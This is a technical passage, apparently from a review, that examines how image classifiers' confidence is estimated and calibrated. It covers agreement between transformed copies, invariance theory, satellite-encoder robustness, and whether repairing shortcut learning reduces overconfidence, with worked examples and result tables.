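If 90% of the copies get the label A, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The estimated probability is then 0.78 with $a = 1$ and 0.93 with $a = 2$, so the share of matching answers is not itself a probability of being right. Pitas and Arbel chose $a$ using labeled validation images.

The formula reconstructs the softmax probability that the service doesn't return. If that probability is overconfident, a perfect reconstruction would be overconfident too. Choosing $a$ on labeled images can correct the average confidence, much as temperature scaling does, but two images with the same share of matching answers will still get the same confidence.

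Pitas and Arbel compared their method with a user who trusts every answer completely. This baseline has a confidence of 1 on every image, so its ECE equals the error rate and its AUROC is 0.5. With random rotations as the transformation, they found:

| Test set and model | Copies per image | ECE, baseline / rotations | AUROC, rotations | Brier score, baseline / rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.063 / 0.028 | 0.875 | 0.126 / 0.117 |
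| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 10 | 0.276 / 0.044 | 0.801 | 0.553 / 0.481 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2 | 0.147 / 0.128 | 0.608 | 0.295 / 0.290 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2 | 0.158 / 0.144 | 0.606 | 0.316 / 0.320 |

Agreement under rotation clearly helps predict errors, since the AUROC was well above 0.5 on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, using two copies gave only a small improvement, and the EfficientNet's Brier score got slightly worse. Accuracy also fell by 0.5 to 3.1 points in these four cases.

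The baseline is too weak for these results to show whether agreement between copies is better than ordinary confidence. With so few copies, it probably isn't better on ImageNet. The ViT in *Beyond Overconfidence* had an ECE of 0.038 without any correction, though that was a different model. A user who has the model's probabilities would need a reason to replace them with a count of agreeing copies.

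Rotations and elastic distortions generally gave better estimates than adding random noise to the pixels. The formula assumes that a transformation disturbs the logits of all images to a similar degree. If noise hardly changes one image's logits but changes another's a lot, the first image will appear more certain even if the top class has the same lead in both. Pitas and Arbel found that this variation between images was greater for noise than for the other transformations.

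Replacing the normal curve with one learned on CIFAR-10 was meant to improve the results with noise. When this curve was applied to CIFAR-100, the ECE for MobileNet, a small network, fell from 0.165 to 0.010, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.538, close to chance. The new scores were almost perfectly calibrated on average but were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. A method based on agreement can therefore have a low ECE even if agreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

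### Changing the style instead of the geometry

Agreement can also serve as a confidence estimate when a model changes during use. Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on unlabeled images as they arrive, often by training it to be more certain of its own predictions. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), one such method roughly tripled a network's calibration error on noisy images. A temperature fitted beforehand doesn't account for these updates.

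Nam and colleagues instead compute each image's confidence from 20 copies that differ in style. They create the copies by changing the responses of the network's first layer rather than the picture itself. Each filter in that layer produces a map of responses, whose mean and standard deviation mostly reflect properties like color, contrast and texture. The method randomly changes the mean and standard deviation but keeps the pattern of responses, which reflects the shapes in the picture. The first estimate of confidence, $\gamma_{\text{style}}$, is the share of copies that keep the predicted class.

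This estimate fails if the model has come to rely on style, because the share of matching answers then no longer indicates whether it has recognized the object. Nam and colleagues therefore make a second set of copies, in which they keep the mean and standard deviation but distort the pattern. If the model still gives the same answer for a share $\gamma_{\text{content}}$ of these copies, the answer probably doesn't depend on the object. The final confidence is

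$$\text{confidence} = \gamma_{\text{style}} \times (1 - \gamma_{\text{content}}).$$

For example, suppose the predicted class stays the same in 19 of 20 style copies. If it stays the same in only two of 20 distorted copies, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If it stays the same in 18 of the distorted copies, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

The study tested five adaptation methods with ResNets and vision transformers on severely corrupted pictures, with either one type of corruption at a time or a changing sequence. It compared the new method with ordinary temperature scaling and three alternatives. MC dropout averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network. TransCal adjusts the temperature by giving some of the original images more weight, and PseudoCal fits it on artificial mixtures of test images. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points:

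| Method | CIFAR-10, one corruption | CIFAR-10, changing | ImageNet, one corruption | ImageNet, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 21.9 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| MC dropout | 13.8 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| TransCal | 44.8 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| PseudoCal | 13.9 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Style agreement | 7.7 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

Across all datasets, style agreement had the lowest error in 63 of 72 comparisons. The paper reports an average advantage of 13 points over the alternatives, but TransCal's very large errors on CIFAR-10 inflate this figure. On ImageNet with changing corruptions, the advantage over PseudoCal was 2.5 points.

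These are the strongest results for agreement as a measure of confidence, but they concern models that adaptation had made overconfident and pictures with severe artificial corruption. The second factor can only lower confidence, which helps overconfident models but could make others underconfident. A network that recognizes a cow despite the distortion would also receive a low score, although its answer may be right. The usefulness of agreement also depends heavily on what the transformation changes. In a separate test, Nam and colleagues found that copies with distorted content gave more than four times the calibration error of copies with altered style.

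### Wrong answers that stay the same

All of these methods can fail when a shortcut survives the transformation. In the earlier example, a cow on a beach had a log-odds of about 0.85 for "cow" from the animal and −2.94 from the sand, so the classifier answered "camel" with a confidence of 0.89. If training has also made the logits 2.2 times too large, the confidence is 0.99. The mirror image contains the same cow and the same sand. Suppose the classifier responds to both in the same way and again answers "camel" at 0.99:

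| Score for the original and its mirror image | Value |
|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | 100% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 |
| Effective invariance | 0.99 |
| Average probability of "camel" | 0.99 |
| Probability of "camel" from the average logits | 0.99 |
| Probability estimated from repeated queries | 1 |

Every score indicates a reliable prediction, and adding more mirrored, slightly rotated or brightened copies would not change this as long as the sand remains recognizable. Of the methods above, only Nam and colleagues' content test might lower the confidence, and only if the classifier still answered "camel" after the distortion.

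Averaging fails here because the copies share the cause of the error. The true class's logit lead in copy $i$ is $m + \varepsilon_i$, where $m$ is common to all copies and $\varepsilon_i$ varies between them. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, their average over $n$ copies has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging five copies therefore removes 80% of the variance but leaves $m$, which includes the sand's contribution, unchanged. Bahat and Shakhnarovich acknowledge in their 2020 paper that copies of one image are not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

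How much this matters depends on how many errors are stable. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 1,000 images and is right on 800. Of the 200 errors, 100 come from shortcuts that survive mirroring, so those predictions never change. Mirroring changes the predicted class for half of the other 100 errors and for 5% of the correct predictions. The predictions that stay the same include 760 correct ones and 150 errors, for an accuracy of 83.5%. Selecting them raises accuracy by only 3.5 points and leaves the classifier overconfident by 11.5 points, so agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because accuracy is only 44% among the 90 predictions that change.

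Many classifiers are trained on mirrored and cropped images, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose their transformations from those commonly used in training. A network that has learned to give the same answer to an image and its mirror image may also give both the same wrong answer. This may be one reason the copies helped less on ImageNet than on STL-10, although the classifiers and datasets also differed in other ways.

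A transformed copy can expose a background shortcut only if it changes the background. In the calibrated version of the example, replacing the sand behind the cow with grass raises the log-odds of "cow" from −2.1 to 3.8, which changes the answer from "camel" at 0.89 to "cow" at 0.98. But the classifier also changes its answer for an equally unclear picture of a camel on sand. It correctly labels the original "camel" at 0.98, then labels the copy with a grass background "cow" at 0.89. The disagreement shows that the answer depends on the background in both cases, but not which of the two original answers is wrong.

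## When invariance itself goes with overconfidence

### An orbit with two labels

An upside-down 6 is a 9, so a classifier that ignores half-turns must get at least one of them wrong. Suppose 70% of the pictures it treats as the same are 6s and 30% are 9s. Its best option is to always answer "6", which is right 70% of the time. It is then calibrated if its confidence is 0.7 and overconfident if its confidence is higher. The wrong invariance limits accuracy, but it causes miscalibration only if the confidence doesn't match that limited accuracy.

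The cross-entropy loss does reward this adjustment. If the classifier gives "6" the probability $p$ for every picture in the orbit, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The loss is 0.61 there and 0.93 at $p = 0.95$. A network without the invariance could keep lowering its training loss by memorizing which pictures are 9s. An invariant network can't, because it gives the 6 and the 9 the same output. If its training set contains many pictures from each orbit, in the same proportions as the test set, it should end up close to calibrated.

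A small training set may contain each handwritten shape only once, so no shape appears with conflicting labels. A large network can then fit all the labels with a confidence near 1. On new digits it would still be right at most 70% of the time, so it would be overconfident by about 0.3 or more. Overconfidence can also arise when the class proportions differ between training and test. If 95% of the training pictures were 6s, the best confidence in training would be 0.95, which is 0.25 too high on the test pictures.

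### Bounds on the calibration error

Berman and colleagues developed a general theory of how invariance affects ECE. They use the distinction between correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry from *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2024), which classifies each transformation of each image separately. Invariance to half-turns can therefore be correct for a handwritten 0 and incorrect for a 6 in the same dataset.

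The theory measures the conflict within an orbit by its *total dissent*, the share of the whole dataset that lies in this orbit but does not carry the orbit's most common label:

$$k(Gx) = \min_{y} \int_{Gx} q(z)\,\mathbf{1}[f(z) \neq y]\,dz.$$

Here $q$ is the density of the images and $f(z)$ is the true label of image $z$. If the 70/30 orbit makes up 60% of a dataset, its total dissent is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. According to a theorem in *A General Theory*, an invariant classifier's error rate is at least the total dissent summed over all orbits. Extrinsic transformations add nothing to this sum because the images they produce have zero density. So if the dataset contains no upside-down cows, the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

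If total dissent is $D$, accuracy is at most $1 - D$, so a model with a mean confidence of $c$ is overconfident by at least $c + D - 1$. With $D = 0.3$ and $c = 0.95$, the model is overconfident by at least 0.25, and its ECE is at least as large.

The bounds that Berman and colleagues derive are different and harder to interpret. Their upper bound starts from the inequality

$$|\text{acc} - p| \;\le\; \left|\text{acc} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| + \left|\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right|,$$

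where $\text{acc}$ is the accuracy at confidence $p$. The second term is at most 1/2. With two classes, they assume that accuracy is at least 1/2 at every level of confidence, since a classifier that did worse could swap its labels. Let $m$ be the smallest share of dissenting images at any level of confidence. Accuracy is then at most $1 - m$, the first term is at most $1/2 - m$, and the ECE is at most $1 - m$. For the 70/30 orbit, the upper bound is 0.7.

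This bound falls as the labels in an orbit conflict more, which could suggest that a wrong invariance improves calibration. In fact, it falls only because lower accuracy leaves less room for underconfidence. The theory treats confidence as a separate output that can take any value from 0 to 1. To reach an ECE of 0.7 on the 70/30 orbit, a model that answers "6" would need a confidence of 0, which a softmax can't produce. The largest possible *over*confidence for a model that gives the most common label occurs at a confidence of 1, and it rises with the conflict:

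| Share of the orbit with the less common label | Upper bound on ECE (confidence 0) | Largest overconfidence (confidence 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worse model can even have the lower upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, 20 colored points lie on a circle, and a classifier has to treat each point and its mirror image alike. Its best possible accuracy is 90% on the right half of the circle and 50% on the left half. For a classifier with the same confidence everywhere, $m$ is 0.3 and the bound is 0.7. For one whose confidence differs between the halves, $m$ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.9. Only the second classifier can be calibrated on both halves, with confidence 0.9 on the right and 0.5 on the left. With confidence 0.7 everywhere, the first would have an ECE of zero but would be overconfident by 0.2 on the left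 half.

The lower bound concerns underconfidence too. On the 70/30 orbit, even a classifier that always answers "9" is right 30% of the time, so any confidence below 0.3 is certainly too low. If $a$ is the smallest accuracy that an invariant classifier could have at any level of confidence, and $r(p)$ is the density of its confidence, then

$$\text{ECE} \ge \int_0^{a} r(p)\,(a - p)\,dp.$$

With $K$ classes, the least common label covers at most $1/K$ of an orbit, so $a$ is at most $1/K$. The largest softmax probability is at least $1/K$, so this bound is zero for every softmax classifier. For a small network whose confidence can fall below $1/K$, Berman and colleagues calculate a bound of 0.001. Their bounds for classification don't establish their conclusion that calibration is "provably worse" when a model's symmetry doesn't match the data.

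### Spirals and galaxies

Experiments by Berman and colleagues provide better evidence. In one, they used artificial points arranged in spirals at two heights, with each spiral belonging to one of two classes. Invariance to height was correct where the spirals had the same labels at both heights and incorrect where the labels were opposite. They varied the share of correct cases from 0 to 100% and compared a network invariant to height with an ordinary one.

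When few cases were correct, the invariant network's accuracy was below about 70% and its ECE reached 25%. As the share of correct cases grew, its accuracy rose and its ECE fell. The ordinary network's accuracy and ECE changed little.

If all cases are incorrect and both heights are equally common, a network that ignores height can be right at most half the time. It could still be calibrated if its confidence were 0.5. With two classes, a softmax confidence can't be lower than that, so a high ECE must come mainly from overconfidence. Berman and colleagues designed the dataset to show that a wrong invariance can harm calibration, so the experiment doesn't show how often it does.

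The second experiment tested a correct invariance. A galaxy has no natural upright position, so rotating a picture of it doesn't change the galaxy's type. The researchers used pictures from two sky surveys to train convolutional networks with built-in invariance to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 rotations, with or without invariance to mirroring. They also blurred the pictures to different degrees, as a telescope's optics would.

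Accuracy generally rose with the number of rotations, especially on pictures with little blur, but ECE went up and down without a consistent trend. The network with 12 rotations had only about 3% more parameters than the ordinary one, so its size is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy. Some of the fluctuation in ECE may be noise, because the researchers used 100 bins instead of the more common 15. Still, a correct invariance improved accuracy without reliably improving calibration. This can happen because a network that is right more often may also become more confident, which leaves the gap between accuracy and confidence unchanged.

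These networks were trained from scratch with invariance built in. A pretrained encoder learns most of its invariance from data, and only approximately, so the theorems don't apply directly. Transformations that destroy part of the evidence are more relevant to pretrained encoders.

### Keeping the class without keeping the confidence

Shrinking a picture preserves its correct label but discards detail. Suppose two equally common photographs look identical once shrunk. At full size, a classifier that makes the best use of the evidence gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the first photograph and 0.15 for the second, which it labels "cat" at 0.85. For the small picture, the right probability of "dog" is the average, (0.95 + 0.15)/2 = 0.55. The classifier therefore still labels the first photograph "dog", but with less confidence, and changes its label for the second from "cat" to "dog". Mean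 confidence and expected accuracy both fall from 0.90 to 0.55.

A model that keeps a confidence of 0.90 on the small pictures is overconfident by 0.35, even though the true label hasn't changed. Ideally, the predicted class would stay the same when a picture is shrunk, but the small picture no longer contains the evidence needed to tell the two photographs apart.

If a model predicted the same class for every picture after it was shrunk, its accuracy would stay the same, and lowering its confidence would make it underconfident. Confidence should fall only as much as accuracy does, and for a single picture it may even rise. If two photographs with "dog" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 become identical, the right probability for both is 0.75, so the model's confidence on the first rises without any miscalibration.

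Jang and colleagues follow a simpler rule, that the classifier should predict the same class with less confidence. This rule should hold for a typical image, but the examples above show that it can fail for an individual image even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

### How ReCal uses this rule

Jang and colleagues built a calibration method, ReCal, on this rule. It fits a separate temperature to each of the four groups described earlier, which differ in whether the predicted class changes and whether confidence rises.

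It starts by choosing a pool of transformations, such as 20 different amounts of shrinking. The classifier processes every validation image and its transformed copies once, and ReCal stores the logits. In each round, it picks one transformation at random, forms the four groups, and finds the best temperature $\hat{T}_g$ for each group. Because a small group could give a misleading temperature, ReCal moves each one toward 1, which means no correction:

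$$T_g = 1 + \frac{n_g}{n}\,(\hat{T}_g - 1).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $n$ is the total across all groups. If the best temperature is 2, a group with 10% of the images gets 1.1 and a group with half of them gets 1.5. ReCal divides the logits of the originals and their copies by these temperatures, then starts the next round with the new logits. It stops when the ECE hardly changes or after a fixed number of rounds. A new image goes through the same sequence of transformations and temperatures.

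If an image belongs to groups with temperatures of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.2, its logits are divided by the product of these temperatures, 1.98. The overall temperature can therefore differ between images, but an image's predicted class never changes. Unlike using a single temperature for all images, this can substantially change which predictions rank as most confident.

To find out whether the groups need different corrections, Jang and colleagues compared their ECE on 25,000 ImageNet test images. The table gives the results for a ResNet-152 when the pictures shrink to half their size. The overall ECE of 0.020 matches that of the network after ordinary temperature scaling, so these errors seem to be what a single temperature leaves behind. The last column is an estimate of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, if its confidences were spread evenly over 15 bins:

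| Reaction to shrinking | Images | ECE | ECE expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes, confidence rises | 2,272 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Class changes, confidence does not rise | 8,444 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Class stays, confidence rises | 3,744 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Class stays, confidence does not rise | 10,540 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

The group that behaves as the rule demands has the lowest error, but it is also the largest. Chance could account for much of the difference between the groups. The results on test images after the full procedure are more informative:

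| Correction | ECE, DenseNet-161 | ECE, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| One temperature | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| ReCal with darkening | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ReCal with shrinking | 0.013 | 0.014 |

A single temperature removes most of the calibration error, and ReCal with shrinking removes about a third of the rest. The Brier score hardly changes, going from 0.319 to 0.318 for the DenseNet and staying at 0.302 for the ResNet on the scale used so far. It should have improved more if the groups had made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

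On the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReCal had the lowest or second-lowest ECE for seven of ten networks, though the best version of ReCal depended on the network. ReCal is also slow to fit, taking 14 to 20 hours on ImageNet, compared with less than 15 minutes for a single temperature.

These results don't show that the loss of information makes the groups useful. ReCal fits many temperatures instead of one, and Jang and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that groups images by their reaction to a harmless change such as mirroring. They also tested ReCal only on ordinary images, but an encoder whose features don't reflect that a picture has become hard to read might be most dangerous on pictures degraded in actual use.

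### Satellite images under clouds

The August 2026 study *Beyond Accuracy* looked for this problem in satellite and aerial images. It compared 16 frozen encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one with random filters as a baseline. The study trained a linear head on each encoder for four classification tasks with 10 to 45 classes. It then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

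They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much the features changed. CKA compares how the features of many images are arranged relative to one another before and after the corruption. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same, apart from rotation and overall scale. Averaged over the corruptions, CKA was about 0.82 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, it fell from 0.93 to 0.71 in the first group and from 0.83 to 0.40 in the second.

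The features of the satellite-pretrained encoders therefore kept their arrangement better, but their calibration suffered more. On clear images, the two groups had almost the same accuracy, at 84.7% and 83.9%, and similar ECEs. The table gives the ECE at the middle level of severity, along with two individual encoders. Panopticon learned from satellite images, and Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from photographs:

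| Test images | Satellite-pretrained, mean | Photograph-pretrained, mean | Panopticon | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Clouds | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Sensor noise | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Motion blur | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The satellite-pretrained group had the higher mean ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Almost every encoder became overconfident, and more so as the corruption became more severe.

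The shares of confident errors reported earlier, 14% for the satellite-pretrained encoders and about 6% for the others, include only wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features moved by more than the median distance. Only half of the images can meet the distance condition, so the total share of confident errors may be higher.

*Beyond Accuracy* tentatively suggests that if corruption hardly changes an encoder's features, the head's confidence hardly drops. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the features didn't change, the predicted classes wouldn't change either and accuracy wouldn't fall. But mean accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of clouds, and the satellite-pretrained encoders were no more accurate under corruption than the others.

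CKA can be high even when every image's features change, because it subtracts the average feature vector before it compares the arrangements of features. If clouds moved the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would remain at 1. The head, which keeps its old weights, could still assign most of the images to one wrong class with high confidence. The encoders with a high CKA may therefore be less invariant than they appear, and such a shift could explain how their accuracy collapses while their confidence stays high.

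Panopticon is an exception to this pattern. Its CKA of 0.79 is close to the average for satellite-pretrained encoders, but only about 3% of its predictions were confident errors of the kind defined above, the lowest share of any encoder measured. So a stable arrangement of features is not enough to cause many confident errors. Panopticon's designers trained it to handle images from any satellite sensor, which might explain the difference, but the study didn't test this.

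Panopticon did not have the lowest ECE, however. Its ECE under corruption was close to the average for encoders pretrained on photographs, and Swin-Tiny's was much lower under clouds. On clear images, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders. Fitting a temperature on clear images raised its ECE under the heaviest clouds by 0.083, which suggests that the temperature was below 1 and that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clear images. As with ConvNeXt on ImageNet, this underconfidence offset part of the later overconfidence, so Swin-Tiny's low ECE under clouds may have little to do with how its features respond to them.

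### Why the link remains a correlation

Across 15 encoders, excluding the random baseline, the rank correlation between CKA and the rise in ECE was positive for all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The median correlation was 0.39, and six of the correlations were statistically significant. But every combination uses the same 15 encoders, so this is much weaker evidence than 15 independent experiments would be.

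The difference between the two groups could produce such a correlation by itself. The photograph-pretrained encoders all had an average CKA between 0.56 and 0.67, while most of the satellite-pretrained ones had a higher average, so any other difference between the groups that affects calibration would also appear to be linked to CKA. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training procedure. Training on photographs often includes random blur and color changes, whereas many of the satellite encoders were trained mainly on cropped, mirrored or partly masked images. Training on blurred images could improve calibration under blur regardless of its effect on CKA.

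The researchers also ran the feature analysis with only one random seed and used only frozen encoders with linear heads. Fine-tuning could change both the features and the confidence.

A causal test would require encoders with the same architecture and training procedure but different training images, as *Beyond Accuracy* proposes. One could also keep the encoder fixed and change its features. For example, subtracting the average shift that clouds cause would leave CKA unchanged. If this removed the overconfidence, the cause would be that shift rather than the stable arrangement that CKA measures.

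## What happens to overconfidence when the cause is repaired

The satellite encoders in *Beyond Accuracy* differed in too many ways to show what made them overconfident. A better test is to change one classifier, since repairing a shortcut or a missing invariance should reduce overconfidence if it was the cause. But a repair also raises accuracy, which reduces overconfidence by itself. If accuracy on cows on beaches rises from 60% to 80% while mean confidence stays at 90%, overconfidence falls from 30 percentage points to 10. A larger encoder that was better at recognizing cows would have the same effect. A repair is therefore evidence about the cause of overconfidence only if calibration improves by more than the gain in accuracy explains.

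### What a repair should change

For shortcuts, the earlier log-odds calculation predicts such a change. Suppose a repair removes the 2.94 that the background contributes and leaves the evidence from the animal as it was:

| Picture | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear cow on sand | camel, 0.89 | cow, 0.70 |
| Clear cow on sand | cow, 0.84 | cow, 0.99 |
| Unclear cow on grass | cow, 0.98 | cow, 0.70 |
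| Clear cow on grass | cow, 0.999 | cow, 0.99 |

After the repair, confidence rises for clear cows on sand and falls for unclear cows on grass. Smaller logits could not produce this pattern, because they lower confidence on every image.

A single temperature cannot produce it either. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.9 on every image and is right on 98% of the aligned images and 82% of the misaligned ones. Calibration requires a temperature of 0.56 for the aligned images and 1.45 for the misaligned ones. If the two groups are equally large, overall accuracy is 90%, so the best single temperature is 1, which leaves every confidence at 0.9. A separate temperature for each group would work, but identifying the misaligned images requires the labels.

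Retraining and augmentation also change the size of the logits. If a new head has smaller weights, the model above might have a confidence of 0.8 everywhere. Its overconfidence on misaligned images would then fall from 0.08 to −0.02, even though it still used the background exactly as before. The difference in overconfidence between the two groups would still be 0.16. A fair test would fit a temperature on the same familiar images before and after the repair, then compare the groups. It would also include a sham repair, such as retraining the head on the same number of images but with the background still predicting the label.

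### Replacing the head

Last-layer retraining freezes the encoder and replaces the head with a new linear one, fitted to the features of held-out images. These images include equal numbers from each combination of label and background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted ten heads to different balanced subsets and averaged their weights. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 from 68.8% to 91.1%.

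For comparison, group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest, reached 90.6% with its own head and 90.0% with a new one. Across all the datasets tested, robust training was at most 1 to 2 points better than ordinary training once both models had new heads. As in the earlier Waterbirds and chest-drain results, the main problem was the head rather than the features.

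In balanced data, every class is equally common on every background, so the logit term that Liu and colleagues derived is the same for all classes and has no effect. A head that fits such data well should show the changes in the table above. Izmailov and colleagues evaluate the repair by worst-group accuracy, or by AUC for X-rays, but neither metric can show whether confidence changed in this way.

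The size of the new logits is hard to predict. The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset would have 224 images, far fewer than the encoder has features. The confidence of a head fitted to so few images depends largely on how strongly the analyst penalizes large weights. Izmailov and colleagues balanced held-out images instead, but the same problem arises whenever the smallest group is tiny. Averaging ten heads reduces the logits, because weights on which the heads disagree partly cancel.

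In the chest-drain experiment, Kina and Petersen found that recalibrating the original model by drain group worked better than last-layer retraining. Recalibration raised a score that combines performance on aligned and misaligned images from 0.37 to 0.73, while retraining raised it to 0.56.

Retraining on balanced data also requires group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) avoids them by using the model's estimated uncertainty to weight the held-out images. The repair then depends on how good that estimate is, and a shortcut may have made it worse.

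### Making the missing pictures

If the training data contain no counterexamples, such as cows on beaches, they have to be generated. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to edit a training picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then checks whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. For example, if the edit turns a blond woman into a blond man, the classifier may no longer answer "blond" even though the hair is the same. The method then adds the edited picture to the training set, still labelled "blond", and retrains the classifier.

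Bender and colleagues measured the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. For the first four tasks in the table, they used 1,000 images with a strong correlation:

| Task and spurious feature | Original (%) | Last-layer retraining (%) | Counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
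| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle, size | 65.9 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

In this comparison, last-layer retraining had perfect group labels, while the counterexample method had none. In most experiments, however, the counterexample method used a teacher network trained on data without the correlation, which few users would have. Its gain was also much smaller with a pretrained encoder. On the tissue images, a network trained from scratch gained 23 points, but a new head on a frozen pathology encoder gained only about 5, from 70.6% to 75.2%.

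As a control, Bender and colleagues tried a teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random. Performance fell to chance, so adding generated pictures is not enough by itself. But the random teacher also filled the training set with wrong labels, so this control doesn't show how correctly labeled but irrelevant pictures would affect confidence.

Background swapping creates new combinations of bird and background more directly. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to separate birds from their surroundings, using 287 pictures with coarse hand-made masks. A second network filled in the background where the bird had been. During classifier training, each bird appeared on randomly chosen backgrounds.

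Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. When the training set included a few misaligned images, last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, and background swapping was more than 2 points better. Without any misaligned images, ordinary training reached 33.4%, last-layer retraining 15.1% and background swapping 92.2%. Heavy general-purpose augmentation, which blends images and changes their colors, lowered the accuracy of ordinary training to 15.9%. They suspect that it made the model rely more on backgrounds.

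This method is close to the experiment needed, since it breaks the correlation during training. But it also resizes, moves and rotates each bird before pasting it, so it trains for invariance at the same time. A study of calibration would have to apply the two changes separately.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) treats the shortcut as a missing invariance. The method gives the network pairs of pictures that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same bird on water and on land. An extra training step makes each feature's contribution to each logit more similar across the two pictures. If the network still classifies the two pictures differently in too many pairs, the method scales down the ordinary training step. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3% on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no waterbirds on land or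 landbirds on water.

A perfect repair of this kind would give the same logits, and so the same confidence, on both backgrounds. But the method also forces pictures of different classes apart by a fixed margin, which may affect the size of the logits. Colored MNIST would have been a convenient dataset for checking confidence, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so an ideal classifier that ignores color has an accuracy and a confidence of 75%. The new method reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 16.1% for ordinary training, but the comparison doesn't include confidence.

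The emphasis on accuracy is common in this field. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) calls worst-group accuracy the "widely accepted metric", and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses it together with average accuracy. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a 42-point gain in worst-group accuracy over an ordinary head on CLIP features, on a benchmark with several shortcuts. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures ECE by group on CelebA, but it corrects the scores of a finished model and doesn't retrain its features. Measuring ECE by group on repaired classifiers would take little extra work, since they already produce the probabilities it requires.

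### Augmentation and the size of the logits

More is known about calibration after training with augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced AugMix in 2020 to improve robustness and calibration. It blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. In *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* (2022), Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan used AugMix to adapt a self-supervised ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10. They also tried RandAugment, which applies random alterations, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion.

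Their calibration error is the square root of the average *squared* gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The values closely resemble those that the same researchers later reported for corrupted pictures, so they probably refer to these:

| Part trained, augmentation | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, none | 74.7 | 0.137 |
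| Whole network, AugMix | 81.4 | 0.089 |
| Whole network, RandAugment | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Head only, none | 69.1 | 0.170 |
| Head only, AugMix | 72.6 | 0.131 |
| Head only, CutMix | 68.9 | 0.133 |

When the whole network was trained, AugMix raised accuracy by 6.7 points and lowered the calibration error by 4.8. If the network was overconfident by a similar amount at every level of confidence, the gain in accuracy is more than enough to explain the better calibration. RandAugment lowered the error by 5.4 points but raised accuracy by only 4.0, which on the same assumption leaves 1.4 points unexplained.

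CutMix, applied while training only the head, reduced calibration error by 3.6 points without raising accuracy. The mixed labels are a likelier explanation than a repaired cause, even though the result would count as a successful test by the simple rule. Mixed labels penalize confidence near 1, much as label smoothing does. The encoder was also frozen, so its features cannot have become more invariant, although the head could have given more weight to stable ones.

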